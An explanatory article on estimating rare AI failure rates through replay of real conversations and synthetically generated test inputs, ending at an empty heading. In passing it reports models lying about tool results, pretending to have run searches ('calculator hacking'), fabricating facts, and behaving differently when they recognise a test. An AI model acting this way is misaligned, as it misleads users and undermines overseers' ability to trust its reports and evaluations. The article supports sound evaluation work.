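# Synthetic generation of realistic test inputs for estimating rare AI failures

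## What is being estimated, and why existing test sets miss it

In synthetic test generation, one language model writes test inputs for another. The first model, called the generator, produces prompts, whole conversations or tasks for an AI agent. Evaluators run the model being tested, called the target model, on these inputs and count how often it fails badly, for instance by coaching a user in self-harm or, when acting as an agent with access to a company's computers, by deleting a live database. Developers want these counts before they release a model, and outside auditors want them too. But the worst failures tend to be rare, and existing test sets seldom contain the situations that trigger them.

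A failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations will happen about five times a day on a service that handles 50 million conversations a day. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives this rate as an example of what its own method would probably miss. The method is to rerun real past conversations with a new model. The chance that any one conversation passes without the failure is 1 − 10⁻⁷, so the chance that all conversations in a run of 1 million pass is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 0.905. About nine times out of ten, then, evaluators would see no failures and release a model that fails this way about five times a day.

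### The failure rate

A failure rate like one in 10 million depends on both what users send and how the model responds. The deployment distribution, written P, is the mix of inputs a model receives in real use, with each kind at its real frequency. An input here means everything the model is given when it answers, which may be one question or a long conversation with documents and tool results.

The response side is a matter of chance too, because language models choose their words partly at random. The same input may produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a sampled answer to one fixed input shows the unwanted behavior. The direct way to measure it is to sample many answers to that input and have a grader, a model or fixed procedure,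 decide which of them count as failures. Writing e(x) for the elicitation probability of input x, the failure rate is its average over the deployment distribution:

failure rate = Σₓ P(x) · e(x)

The formula multiplies each possible input's share of traffic by the chance that the model fails on it, then adds up the products. Nobody can compute this sum directly because there are far too many possible inputs. Evaluators estimate it by drawing inputs from P, or from something they hope resembles P, and counting failures.

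Under this formula, a model's failure rate is defined only for a given use, so the same model may have quite different rates in a coding assistant and a companionship app. Even a small rate is likely to produce failures at large volume. Where a single failure is already too many, the relevant number is the probability that n queries produce at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. It equals 1 − ∏(1 − e(xᵢ)) and climbs towards 1 as n grows, even if every e(xᵢ) is tiny.

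### Two kinds of rarity

The same failure rate can arise in two very different ways. If a tenth of conversations ask for help with an email, and the model goes badly wrong on one in a million of those, the overall failure rate is one in 10 million. The rate is the same if a certain kind of request turns up once in 5 million conversations and the model fails on it half the time.

These are separate problems for a tester. Email requests are plentiful, but it takes about a million answers to see one failure. The unusual request would need only two answers on average, but the tester has to find that request first, and resampling the email requests won't produce it.

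In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that checking only a model's most likely response can miss many harmful outputs. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak (a wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Grader mistakes could inflate the second figure, since a grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a hit on about 63 percent of requests. But the same grader found hits on only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably do not account for most of the Llama figure. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang,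 Mittal and colleagues (2026) also hold the input fixed and estimate how often a rare output follows.

Synthetic inputs do little for rarity of this sort. Another thousand machine-written email requests are no better than the thousand already in the logs. Synthetic inputs are useful for finding rare inputs on which the model often fails, and some evidence suggests that such inputs matter. Jones and colleagues observe that risk often comes from the few queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that failures concentrate in part of the space from which its tests are drawn. However, the two kinds of rarity are harder to separate in practice than in the example. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a rare phrasing of a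 common request may behave like a rare input.

### What a clean result can bound

When a test finds no failures at all, it still puts a ceiling on the failure rate, and the ceiling is easy to derive. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean result, allowing a 5 percent risk of error, is the p that solves

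(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations based on short series of patients. In the series they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the upper limit on the true rate ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

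One million conversations without a failure thus bound the failure rate at about 3 in a million, thirty times the rate in the opening example. To lower that bound to one in 10 million, evaluators would need about 30 million such conversations. Public test sets are far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A model that failed once in 10,000 such prompts would get a perfect score 94.9 percent of the time.

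Even these limits are generous, because they assume independent trials. Test prompts often come in families that share a template, and a model that passes one member tends to pass the rest. Under the standard approximation that Kaur applies, families of 25 prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 reduce a set's effective size to 29 percent of its nominal size, so 520 prompts would give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

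### Why curated test sets do not fill the gap

Evaluators can record test inputs by taking real conversations from a service's logs, curate them by writing or selecting a fixed set of prompts, or have a generator write synthetic ones. Recorded inputs occur at their real frequencies, so evaluators can estimate a new model's failure rate directly through replay, in which the model answers the opening part of a real conversation. But a log contains only what users have already sent, and the arithmetic above shows how large it would have to be to estimate rare failure rates.

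Curated sets seem a natural complement because their makers look for trouble, but they are small and mostly test risks their makers already knew about. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day in use. The narrow coverage is arguably the bigger problem, and it results from how people build the sets. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the makers of HarmBench, another standard collection, used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of large AI companies into guidelines, designed requests by hand that break laws or norms, and filtered out any request with a plausible innocent use. This leaves unambiguous requests for things that companies had already thought to forbid. The filter would remove a question about medication doses that might come from a nurse or from a person in crisis, even though a model could go wrong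 on just that sort of question in use. Other benchmarks have similar limits. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, classed 81 percent as testing only known risks that their makers had defined in advance, and found two that addressed entirely unforeseen ones.

Kaur measured how much such test sets differ from ordinary traffic by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The study scored the similarity of prompts both by the words they share, with rare words counting for more, and by sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

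| Average similarity | Shared words | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts resemble one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resemble real queries. Some gap is expected, since prompts on a single theme will resemble one another more than they resemble mixed traffic. It may be more telling that, on two further measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both does not bring an evaluator much closer to deployment. Kaur acknowledges that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how close the benchmarks come to real attack traffic, which is what their designers were aiming for. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle that question.

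The distance matters because the rule of three holds only for the distribution that the evaluator sampled. Suppose a model fails only in conversations of more than fifty turns. A benchmark of single questions will show no failures, however large it is, and the upper limit computed from it will apply only to single questions, so it can't be used for the service. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one distribution places no upper bound on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two.

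Curated sets also don't reflect how often users ask about each topic, so a benchmark with equal numbers of prompts on two topics gives them equal weight even if one is much more common in use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of a topic's prompts that a model does not refuse by the topic's prevalence in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, refusal rates of 97.8 percent on self-harm and 95.1 percent on hateful or toxic content become estimated frequencies of about 1 and 7 unrefused prompts per 100,000 queries. This is a coarse step towards the failure-rate formula. It assumes that the benchmark's self-harm prompts are a fair sample of what users write about self-harm, and the way people build benchmarks gives little reason to believe that they are.

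Models can also often tell a benchmark from real use. Recognizing that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, may change a model's behavior. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures both unprompted awareness, when a model mentions a test without being asked, and prompted awareness, when it is asked to tell test from deployment. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts this way, it labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of those from production traffic. It seemed to rely largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions.

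A model that identifies a test when asked may not have noticed it at the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may also notice a test without saying so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the British institute reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time when asked afterwards but mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3 percent of the time. The same paper cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing models' awareness of being tested shifted their safety-relevant behavior in different directions. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a recognizable test makes a model look safer than it is and add a margin to compensate.

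### What synthetic inputs have to supply

Using a machine to write the prompts does not by itself solve these problems. A language model called Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored wrote AdvBench's 520 prompts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled them with other benchmarks and removed near-duplicates and a few excluded items, which left 360 of the 520. A generator without a seed tends to repeat itself, so current methods give it one, such as a summary of a cluster of real traffic or a description of an imagined user.

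To help estimate a failure rate, synthetic inputs must cover the tail, meaning the inputs that are individually rare in deployment and among which failures may concentrate. A test cannot detect failures in situations the generator never writes. The inputs also need a known frequency, because finding an input that makes a model fail does not establish how often the failure occurs, as Yang and colleagues note of red teaming, the deliberate search for such inputs. The mix of inputs the evaluator tests is the proposal distribution, Q, which may heavily over-represent rare situations on purpose compared with the deployment distribution, P. If the evaluator knows by how much, an importance weight, the ratio P(x)/Q(x), can scale each result back to its real share of traffic.

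The two requirements conflict, because the further the generator's inputs move from those in the logs, the less an evaluator can use the logs to estimate how often such inputs occur. If 3 percent of a generator's prompts involve a user who is hiding an overdose, that rate reflects the generator and its instructions, so the rate among real users has to come from another source.

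## When replaying real conversations is enough

Replay uses real conversations at their real frequencies, so evaluators can estimate a failure rate without importance weights. A generator's biases don't affect the estimate, and the target model seldom identifies the inputs as tests. Synthetic generation is therefore worth using only when it offers something replay cannot. OpenAI has tested replay by using it to make forecasts and comparing them with what happened after release.

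### How a replay forecast works

Williams and colleagues randomly sample user messages from the recent traffic of a deployed model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix. The target model then writes only the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the live product. The earlier replies in the prefix come from the older deployed model, and no user reacts to the new response. In the team's early experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

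An automated audit then searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. The team adds any new kinds to its list, writes grading instructions for each category and freezes them. The forecast is the share of responses that the grader flags. After the release, the team runs the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compares the two rates. A close match shows that replay reproduced what the grader would report in production, but not that the grader is right, since the same grader produced both rates.

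The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven are disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the rest are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

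Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. For the earlier models, the team reconstructed what replay would have predicted. It registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the pipeline and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Nobody could have fitted these to the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the release. The March forecasts were early enough, but they didn't beat either of the study's two baselines by a significant margin.

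### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, as one baseline for comparison with replay. The set covers nine categories of disallowed content, so three model changes give 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times (92 percent) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54 percent). Across all 27 cases, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. In a forum post about the work, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92 percent to their GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4.

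Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of the set's extremism prompts, so the set could not show whether the failure rate rose or fell. The real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. A small curated set cannot detect changes in rates this low, however difficult its prompts are.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The study measures error as the factor between forecast and outcome, so if the true rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5 times, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. Accuracy was uneven, as the GPT-5.4 forecasts show.

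| Flagged responses per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted a steep fall, but the real rate was 21 times the predicted one.

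The other baseline simply assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The team had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat it, and the results gave no support. To compare the two, they scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the grader flags K of N responses and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviors, because they weigh more in this score, and without fabricated facts it would have favored replay. It had in fact favored replay, though not significantly, until the team corrected errors in the baselines. One of these was a copying mistake that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The corrections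 also weakened replay's advantage over the challenging prompts, and because they came after the outcomes were known, Williams and colleagues no longer treat that advantage as confirmed.

Replay came closer to the new model's rate than the previous model's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. But a forecast of no change can't warn of an increase. A developer deciding on a release would probably benefit more from advance notice that lying about tools would triple than from slightly better average accuracy over categories that hardly changed.

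### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can fail because users of the new model write different things from users of the old one, which Williams and colleagues call prefix shift. It can also fail because the replay setting differs from the live product, for example in how tools respond. They call this a lack of environment fidelity. To separate the two, they waited until GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own and then replayed GPT-5.4 on it. In this control run the prefixes are right by construction, so any remaining gap from the real rate comes from the environment. The error in the forecast is then a product of two ratios:

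forecast / actual rate = (forecast / control run) × (control run / actual rate)

The ratio of the forecast to the control run reflects prefix shift, and the ratio of the control run to the actual rate reflects the environment. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel, so a good forecast does not prove that both are close to 1.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so prefix shift can explain at most that much of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used in production, and they have since replaced it.

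This is encouraging because developers can fix a test environment but cannot make future users write like past ones. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were deployed only a few months apart in much the same product, so the small effect of prefix shift is weak evidence about larger changes. Rates also varied considerably while a single model was deployed. In the typical category, they varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison. The team concludes that the most recent traffic is probably the best to replay.

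OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, called the pipeline experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reported a control run of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, in which the estimates differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. OpenAI also began comparing replays of GPT-5.6 Sol with replays of GPT-5.5, so that biases common to both largely cancel. However, it had changed the pipeline so much since April that it could not fairly score its GPT-5.5 forecasts. Forecasts built on synthetic inputs would also be of little use if the measurement procedure changed before the outcomes were known.

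### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside auditors have no access to such logs. To see what auditors could do without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. The conversations are real, but they reflect a particular kind of use. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9 percent asked for help with writing and 6.7 percent for help with code. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged more than a tenth of all user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

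Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of production failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An auditor could therefore use public data to estimate the rough size of a failure rate, but would pick the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

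In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a separate OpenAI post, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extend the test to five models and 19 categories. Ninety-five percent of their forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is close enough to tell common failures from rare ones because the rates span four orders of magnitude. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production, although the conversations predate the behavior by more than a year. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also ran the test with it hidden from the grader. The average error on misaligned behaviors rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

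The forecasts were much worse for the six categories closest to agent work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 over all misaligned behaviors, so the two must come from different calculations, and the 37 is better evidence that these forecasts were worse than of how much worse they were. Worse forecasts for agent work are plausible because about 67 percent of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

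The difficulty is partly that WildChat is two to three years older than the traffic it is meant to represent, and newer public data don't easily fix this. A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and used only the data from before September 2024. It is also unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models, since its users were talking to OpenAI's.

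Sheahan and Carroll also tried replaying conversations with other companies' models, though they had no production rates to check the results against. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that appear in both sets of results, the ranking almost perfectly matched (a rank correlation of 0.973) one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. Ordinary chats might reveal a general tendency that also governs the serious cases. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that common faults such as overcompliance and made-up facts drive Petri's overall scores too. If so, the agreement is no evidence that either method measures rare failures. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge gave nearly the same ranking, but o3 comes from the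 same company as GPT-5.4 Thinking and may share its preferences.

### Where replay stops

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would have only a 63 percent chance of containing at least one case.

For misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for, the limit is higher. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A behavior with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should appear 20 times on average in 700,000 responses, and has about a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten such behaviors, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5 percent. If the assumption holds, the audit can therefore rule out new behaviors that occur at least about once in 35,000 responses. The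 evidence for the assumption is thin, because the team could test the audit on only one new behavior, calculator hacking, which was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is nearly 300 times rarer than this limit.

A large developer can study rarer failures before it needs a generator, because its logs hold far more than a million conversations. On a service with 50 million conversations a day, a request that occurs once in 5 million conversations appears in the logs about ten times a day, but finding it is hard. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for the bias afterwards. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a related tool, LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for evaluation. Such a search keeps the inputs real, but it can only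 find situations that have already arisen and that the classifier can recognize.

When a company adds a new feature, such as letting its chatbot make payments, searching its logs won't show how people will use it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that replay would still work after such a step change, and that new capabilities may bring rare failures that old prefixes don't trigger. A company launching its first product has no logs to replay.

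Because replay regenerates a single response, it can also miss failures that build up as a user and the target model influence each other. OpenAI covers some of these in separate tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that the error rates from these tests do not represent average traffic. For agents, replay requires simulation even to produce one response, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being studied. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tool results.

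Logs also leave out some of the traffic that matters. The main study excluded business accounts, use through the API (the interface other companies use to build on OpenAI's models), the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded Temporary Chats, where people may well raise matters they would rather keep off the record. The forecasts cover only the remaining traffic, and a larger sample of it would not reveal whether failures are more common in the excluded part.

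The choice between replay and generation thus depends on which real conversations an evaluator has and how rare the failure is.

| Situation | Choice | How to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Recent logs of the same product, and failures common enough to appear many times in the sample | Replay | Sample at random, freeze the graders and forecasts, and score them after release |
| Rarer failures, on requests that users already make | Replay | Search the logs for such requests, test more of them than their real share, and correct for this in the rate |
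| Situations with very few real examples | Combine | Use the real examples as seeds for synthetic ones, and take their frequency from the logs |
| Failures that develop over many turns | Combine | Start from real prefixes and let a simulated user continue |
| A new feature or tool in an existing product | Combine | Replay the old uses, generate the new ones, and state the assumed share of each |
| A new product without logs | Generate | Report the rate as conditional on an assumed mix of inputs, and switch to replay once traffic exists |
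| Traffic missing from the logs, such as API use | Generate | Report the result separately from the replay forecast |
| An outside auditor studying ordinary chat | Replay | Use public conversations, and expect errors of two to three times or more |
| An outside auditor studying agents | Generate | Look for failures and compare models, without claiming a deployment rate |

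## Writing prompts from clusters of real traffic

A cluster of similar conversations makes a useful seed because it comes with a count. If 2 percent of sampled conversations ask about medication, the evaluator knows how much weight synthetic questions about medication should carry. Writing wₖ for the share of traffic in cluster k, and rₖ for the average elicitation probability over the real inputs in that cluster, the formula for the failure rate becomes

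failure rate = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ

Counting conversations gives wₖ, but rₖ has to be estimated from the synthetic prompts. That estimate is reliable only if the prompts resemble the cluster's real inputs in the ways that affect the failure.

### From conversations to clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe *Clio*, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot without having staff read the conversations. Clio turns raw conversations into short descriptions with counts, which is what a test generator needs, although they did not design it for writing tests.

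The meaning of each cluster's share depends on how the evaluator draws the sample. In some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly, with equal probability. In others, they sampled the model's replies and kept the latest one from each conversation, so a conversation with twenty replies was up to twenty times as likely to be included as one with a single reply. Direct sampling suits a failure rate per conversation, while sampling replies comes closer to a rate per reply. The main study of Claude's use drew a million conversations from eight days in October 2024, so its shares may not hold at exam time or in tax season.

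In Clio, a small language model then answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user's overall request is. It is instructed to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without personal information or proper nouns. An automated auditor found private information in about 10 percent of 5,000 raw conversations, about 1.5 percent of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. Removing proper nouns can make tests miss failures, because a model may fail only when a request names a real person or company. Tamkin and colleagues accept that their privacy measures may hide clusters about some public figures and organizations.

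The facets, or properties, that Clio records for each conversation include the user's request, the language, the number of turns and a score for how concerning the conversation is. An evaluator who wants to generate prompts also needs facets that might change how the target model behaves, such as message length, tone, spelling and whether the user supplied the material the request depends on. The labels in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) cover part of this by separating requests for new material from requests to alter material the user has provided. The evaluator has to get length and spelling from the original message, because the summary doesn't contain them.

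Next, an embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. The k-means algorithm then groups the conversations into k clusters. It places k centers among the summaries, assigns each conversation to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its conversations, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. A larger model reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster. A cluster's traffic share is its number of conversations divided by the sample size.

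Tamkin and colleagues regard types of conversation as a continuum rather than separate groups, so the number of clusters, k, mainly determines how finely the conversations are divided. With few clusters, a seed may be as broad as "help with code", and what gets written within it depends on the generator's habits. With many clusters, the seeds are specific but the counts become unreliable. If a cluster has 10 sampled conversations, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18. The choice of k barely affects the cost. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, of which $45 paid for extracting facets, a step that costs the same for any number of clusters.

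The pipeline's mistakes carry over into the shares. Reviewers checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96 percent accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. An evaluator who used these summaries would therefore probably overstate the traffic in harmful clusters and miss ordinary requests in the same conversations. The reviewers also found that about 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

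### What a cluster summary loses

Tamkin and colleagues print several messages from WildChat, a public chat collection, next to the summaries and cluster names that Clio gave them. One user asked, "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The summary replaced the broken English with a grammatical request for help reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model. The cluster name left out GPU consumption and mentioned only technical guidance on developing such models. Another user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. The summary changed this to digital marketing, and the cluster name mentioned social media captions on "diverse topics".

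Some loss is unavoidable, since a description of a group has to leave out what its members don't share. But the lost details may be the ones that cause failures. Suppose that in a tenth of a cluster's messages the user refers to material without including it. The target model invents the missing material in 5 percent of these cases, and makes a comparable mistake on 0.1 percent of the other messages. The cluster's failure rate is then

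0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0059

A generator that always writes complete requests would give an estimate of 0.001, which is about six times too low, even if the evaluator knows the cluster's traffic share exactly.

### What to show the generator

The simplest seed is the cluster summary alone. It reveals little about any user, but it leaves every other detail to the generator's defaults, so fifty prompts from one summary may all be tidy requests of about the same length.

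Sampling attributes for each prompt restores some of the variation. The evaluator draws a length, a tone, a spelling quality and an amount of missing context, and instructs the generator to write accordingly. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar to create synthetic conversations for testing Clio. They started from broad categories, had Claude divide these into narrower ones and write prompts for each, and varied the length, tone and language at random. The conversations were spread evenly over 15 languages, which was suitable for checking whether Clio worked in all of them, but estimating a failure rate would require the languages to appear at their real frequencies.

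Privacy rules at Adobe limited training on users' queries, so *RouteNator* (Belavadi, Vatsa and colleagues, 2025) generates synthetic training data for a model that turns requests in design software into function calls, either to search for existing content or to generate new content. The system keeps many prompt templates, each for a certain length, function or type of content. To reflect real frequencies, a router picks among them at random with probabilities weighted by statistics about the whole population of users, so the generator doesn't need access to real queries.

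Such statistics can still miss a lot, as the query lengths show. Belavadi and colleagues report that the middle half of their generated search queries had a similar range of lengths to the real ones. The real queries had a median of 4 words and a mean of 7. Since the shorter half averaged at most 4 words, the longer half must have averaged about 10 or more. But the system capped generated queries at 10 words, which excludes the long queries that raise the real average. If a model failed mainly on long, rambling searches, tests built this way would not reveal it.

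Attributes also depend on one another. Users who paste in a long document may often give no instructions with it, and sampling length and instructions separately would make that combination too rare. Picking a real conversation at random from the cluster and giving the generator all of its attribute values, but none of its text, keeps combinations in the seeds at roughly their real frequencies. This is easier than estimating the frequency of every combination, which isn't practical because five attributes with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, more than many clusters have conversations. However, an unusual combination might identify the person who wrote the message.

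Real examples in the generator's prompt preserve details that nobody thought to list as attributes. Descriptions can leave out a lot. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), for example, uses descriptions of users' goals that deliberately omit copied code, literal text, variable names, exact formatting requirements, detailed constraints and any account of the user's behavior. This keeps a simulated user from receiving the real user's material in advance. In a seed for failure testing, the same omissions would remove many possible triggers.

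A generator shown real examples may copy them, which exposes users' words and produces prompts that add little to replaying real traffic. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which concerns training data, gives the generator a persona (a description of an imagined user) and one sample conversation, and tells it to imitate the style but write about a different topic. This reduces copying of content, but it may also separate a style from the topics where it normally occurs, for example by producing questions about grief in the clipped style of someone debugging code.

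Whichever seed they choose, evaluators need to set aside some real conversations that the generator never sees. Otherwise, the generator can score well in a later comparison with real traffic by copying. *Mine, Sample, Render* built its scheme for simulating users from 600 WildChat conversations and kept these separate from the 5,000 it used for evaluation. It also excluded conversations of 30,000 characters or more from the candidates for the 600, although rare failures could occur in very long conversations.

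### From one summary to four prompts

One of Clio's WildChat clusters is named "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics". A real message in it asks which of several issues did not divide the American colonists from England, but the message as printed doesn't list the issues. It ends with "(1 Point)", which suggests that a student pasted it from an online quiz. A good response would ask for the answer options instead of inventing some and picking one.

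Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often the target model does this and has a generator write one prompt from each of four seeds.

| Seed | Generated prompt | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster summary only | "Could you help me with this question? Which law angered the American colonists? A) Stamp Act B) Homestead Act C) Civil Rights Act D) Social Security Act" | The topic and the task | It is polite and complete, so the model has nothing to invent |
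| Summary, plus: short, careless spelling, options missing | "which of these was a cause of the french revolutoin" | It can trigger the failure, and on a new topic | It lacks the traces of a pasted quiz, such as the point value |
| Summary, plus: formal, source text supplied | "Please write ten multiple-choice questions for my class, based on the chapter on the First World War below." | It covers requests to create questions, which the other three prompts miss | The chapter isn't there, although the real user supplied one |
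| Summary, plus the real message | "Which of the following was NOT a tax that the Colonists objected to (1 Point)" | It has the pasted format and the missing options | It is close to a copy, and tests little that replay would not |

Prompts like the one from the summary alone would make the failure look too rare. The request without its chapter would make it look too common, since the target model may invent the contents of a chapter that the real user supplied. A generator can easily mention an attachment without writing it, so evaluators need to check that the material is present whenever the seed calls for it.

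The second prompt is the closest to a useful test, but only because the evaluator had recorded missing options as an attribute. Its weight in the estimate depends on how often real messages in the cluster have that attribute, and the cluster summary does not include that frequency.

### Quotas, duplicates and filters

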